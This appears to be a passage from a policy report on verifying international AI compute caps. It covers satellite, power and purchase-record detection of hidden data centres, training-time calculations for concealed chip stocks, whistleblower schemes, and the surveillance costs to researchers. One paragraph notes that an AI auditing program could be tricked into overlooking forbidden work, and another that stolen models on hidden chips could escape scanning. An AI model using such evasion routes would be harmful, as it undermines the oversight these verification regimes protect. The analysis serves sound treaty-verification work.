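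Researchers can trace more chips to an owner than to a building. Of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents, 15.7 million (78%) belong to companies that Epoch AI could name. Another 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown ones. It helps that ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* attributes 71% of the world total at the end of 2025 to five American companies.

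Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that around a million chips may be unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That limit is too high to be reassuring, because a million H100s could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about three days. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese figures and doesn't show where a company keeps its chips or who rents them.

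### Images from above

Epoch AI's researchers recognise an AI data centre by its outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and nearby electrical substation. A similar building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Analysts can estimate a site's power from the number and size of its cooling fans. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses this method and company disclosures to estimate that a site in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of power and 81,000 H100-equivalents.

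Commercial satellite images start at roughly $15 per square kilometre, so imaging all 9.6 million square kilometres of China once would cost at least $144 million. A government without its own satellites could afford that. Repeated images also show land clearing and construction, which are harder to disguise than a finished building. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, find that imaging works best during construction and maintenance even for data centres on the seabed, which they consider an unlikely way to evade a treaty.

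Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable above about 10 MW, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. They rely on a program by Joshua Clymer that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Cooling equipment probably explains the difference. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a cooling tower on a 10 MW site of 2,000 square metres stands out. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket.

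The 10 MW limit rests on one study of data centres that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to hide. A data centre's appearance can mislead even when nobody intends it to. Epoch AI notes that standard Amazon data centres have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Huawei's largest data centre looks like a European town with a clock tower, and a permanent low hum is one clue to its purpose, according to The Star's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026).

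Infrared images can help show whether a finished building is in use, but factories and power stations give off heat too. Aircraft provide more detail than satellites, if the state being searched lets them in. From 2002, the Open Skies Treaty let its members fly over each other's territory with agreed cameras, but the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

### Electricity, purchases and signals

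Data centres use a lot of electricity day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. A verifier with access to electricity records could look for this steady demand, but the search would also find smelters, paper mills, chip factories, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW. A search for sites using as little as 1 MW would also find supermarkets and cold stores. A site that generates its own power may not appear in the records at all.

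Scher and colleagues think governments could share electricity data fairly easily because it is less sensitive than most intelligence. That may be true of a town's total consumption, but hourly records for a single factory can show when it cuts production.

Purchase records can also help reveal undeclared data centres. Baker and colleagues point out that data centres need many specialised components besides AI chips, and suppliers keep records of what they sell. Building permits can be just as useful. In the United States, backup diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit, which lists their number and power and is often available online. Permits are harder to find in many other countries, so an inspector relying on public documents would learn more about American sites than Chinese ones. A fair agreement would have to require both sides to provide the same records.

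Intercepting a site's communications is of limited use for detecting a training run, because most of the run's traffic stays inside the building. Ground sensors can detect vibrations from cooling machinery, even if it is underground, but someone has to place them near a suspected site first.

Combining methods narrows the search. In a hypothetical country with 100,000 large buildings, images make 1% look suspicious, and 5% of those have an unusual power demand. If the two signs are independent, inspectors have 50 compliant buildings to visit instead of 1,000. They could then request challenge inspections. At declared sites, Baker and colleagues suggest checking the building's design for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

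An agreement can also bar states from obstructing the search. Nuclear arms treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each side to monitor the other's compliance with its own satellites and other technical means, and forbade interference with them. SALT I also banned deliberate concealment that would impede this monitoring.

| Method | What it can detect | What innocent activity it may expose |
|---|---|---|
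| Satellite images | New buildings, cooling equipment, generators and substations | Military bases, factory expansions and private land |
| Infrared images | Heat from a building in use | When factories are working |
| Aircraft | The same features in more detail | Activity in yards and streets |
| Electricity records | Large, steady power use | A company's production schedule |
| Purchases, shipments and permits | Chips, cooling equipment and generators with no declared destination | Suppliers, prices and plans for expansion |
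| Interception and hacking | Messages about a secret project | Private and commercial messages |
| Ground sensors | Vibrations from machinery | Work at neighbouring sites |
| Informants and whistleblowers | A project's existence, purpose and staff | Lawful secrets; people whom an informant falsely accuses |
| Interviews | Contradictions and gaps in a project's official history | Researchers' contacts, careers and unpublished ideas |

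### What 10,000 hidden chips could do

Suppose a state hides 10,000 H100-class chips. Each has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, and a training run might use 40% of it. Together the chips deliver

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second

A run of 10^25 FLOP would then take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 290 days. The table gives the same calculation for other sites.

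| Hidden H100s | Approximate power | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |

These times may be too long. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, for which an H100's peak speed is about twice as high. A cautious verifier would halve all the times in the table.

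Satellite images can help verify compliance with a cap of 10^26 FLOP. A site just small enough to escape them would need most of a year to exceed the cap, or about five months with 8-bit numbers, and other methods might expose it in the meantime. The images are less useful for lower caps, because the number of chips needed to exceed a cap in the same time falls in proportion to the cap. A site with 1,000 chips could exceed a cap of 10^25 FLOP in that time, and a container with 100 chips could exceed the cap of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose.

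The problem also grows under a fixed cap as training becomes more efficient. In two years, at the rate assumed earlier, 880 H100s could replace today's 7,900, and they would need less than 1 MW. Scher and Thiergart add that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. A state that could hide the newest chips would then need only about 0.3 MW. It could also divide the work among several small sites, so finding every large data centre would not rule out a large hidden capacity.

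Negotiators therefore can't choose a threshold on safety grounds alone and expect satellites to detect violations. If they think danger begins at 10^24 FLOP, the agreement has to rely much more on accurate chip records and people willing to talk. They also have a reason to start keeping records early. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes to a monitored site, any hidden stock must date from before the agreement.

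### Informants, whistleblowers and interviews

People can expose a site of any size. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which inspectors visited the following year. Intelligence agencies can recruit informants or follow payments for chips and staff. Employees who think a project is dangerous may also report it.

The chance that someone reports a secret project depends on how many people know about it. If each member had, for example, a 1% chance per year of reporting it, the chance of at least one report within a year would be 87% with 200 members and 18% with 20. The real chance could be lower, since a government would choose loyal people and watch them closely. Fear of punishment could also deter them. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear programme in 1986, spent 18 years in prison.

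In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher suggests offering whistleblowers money, anonymity, and asylum for themselves and their families. He models the payments on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Large rewards would attract false accusations, so inspectors would need other evidence before acting on a report. He also proposes that world leaders publicly declare that joining a secret project is a serious offence, even under orders, which could make employees more willing to refuse or report it.

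Inspectors could also interview researchers and officials, just as inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This would protect the researcher from foreign inspectors but make it harder to speak against the government. Before the 2003 war, many Iraqi scientists refused to meet UN inspectors in private, even though Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes years earlier.

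### Research that needs no large building

Many new algorithms need only a few chips to develop. An experiment of about 10^21 FLOP, which eight H100s could finish in under four days, would fall below even the lowest compute threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

Scher considers three kinds of violator: secret state projects, known AI companies, and academics or other researchers with few resources. He lists 28 possible mechanisms. Eight are for discovering or preventing secret projects, 12 are for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves, five are for checking what declared chips do, and three are for stopping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Some, such as staff training, support verification but are not checks themselves.

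At a declared company, an AI program could read all code, experiment logs and research documents and report only likely violations to inspectors, which would keep lawful methods secret. But inspectors would have to make sure that the program had access to everything and that nobody had tricked it into overlooking forbidden work. The company could also admit permanent auditors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. A much cheaper option is to have at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no forbidden research is under way, but Scher thinks a competent cheater could easily get around this.

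Scher proposes that inspectors review the code for training runs on monitored clusters and look for unfamiliar methods, because researchers eventually need more chips to test their ideas at scale. A secret team might develop a new method on a few hidden chips, but it would risk exposure if it tried to use the method at a known data centre. The review can't stop the team from using a large hidden data centre, and Scher regards that possibility as the hardest problem in verifying limits on research.

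Inspectors could also test models for unexplained improvement. If an agreement has frozen both compute and research, a model that is much better than expected suggests a violation. But capability is hard to predict, so Scher treats such a result only as a reason to investigate.

Secret projects will be harder to detect once AI systems can do most of the research themselves. A project that now needs both experts and chips may then need only chips and a copy of a capable model, leaving few employees to report it. Companies could scan everything their models read and write for signs of forbidden research, but this wouldn't cover a stolen copy on hidden chips. Governments could instead try to prevent the development of models that can do AI research, for instance by limiting computer code to 5% of the training data and requiring low scores on tests of AI research. Scher concedes that nobody can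 currently prove an upper limit on what a model can do.

### The cost to researchers' freedom

To check compliance with limits on research, officials would have to monitor people's laptops, conversations and unpublished ideas. Scher's list of methods includes monitoring software on work devices, review of papers before publication, sting operations and lie detectors. He warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research.

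Democracies have misjudged scientists too. From 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department ran its China Initiative against economic espionage. Several cases against academics collapsed, and many researchers of Chinese origin became afraid to work with colleagues in China. An international agreement could make such mistakes more common, because a government might have to show its rival that it was pursuing violators.

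Screening large numbers of researchers with lie detectors would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose 10,000 people take the test and ten of them are doing forbidden research. If the test catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, it flags nine violators and 999 innocent people. These rates are invented, and scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable screening tools. Scher thinks even a weak result could be a useful reason to investigate further, but that could subject the 999 innocent people to searches and damage their careers.

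Rules on publication are difficult to apply fairly because nobody can be sure what a piece of research will lead to. A vague ban would give officials wide discretion, but narrowing it would make it easier to avoid. Under American law, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. In 1979 the US government used this law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. AI researchers publish much more openly than weapons designers, so a similar rule would change their daily work far more.

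To reduce the danger, Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches, and that automated reviews could involve a human only when they found a likely violation. He also notes that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer objections than closely monitoring people. Monitoring AI systems would still affect people if it meant reading what they ask their AI models, so companies would have to discard everything unrelated to the agreement.

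The most intrusive methods are also hard to justify by their results. Whistleblower programmes threaten researchers' freedom much less than routine surveillance does, and Scher ranks them among the best ways to find secret projects. He expects academics with few resources to make slow progress, if any, unless they discover a completely new approach. An agreement could therefore monitor large companies and clusters closely and leave most university researchers alone. The verifier would have to accept that a small group with an important idea might go unnoticed until it needed more chips.
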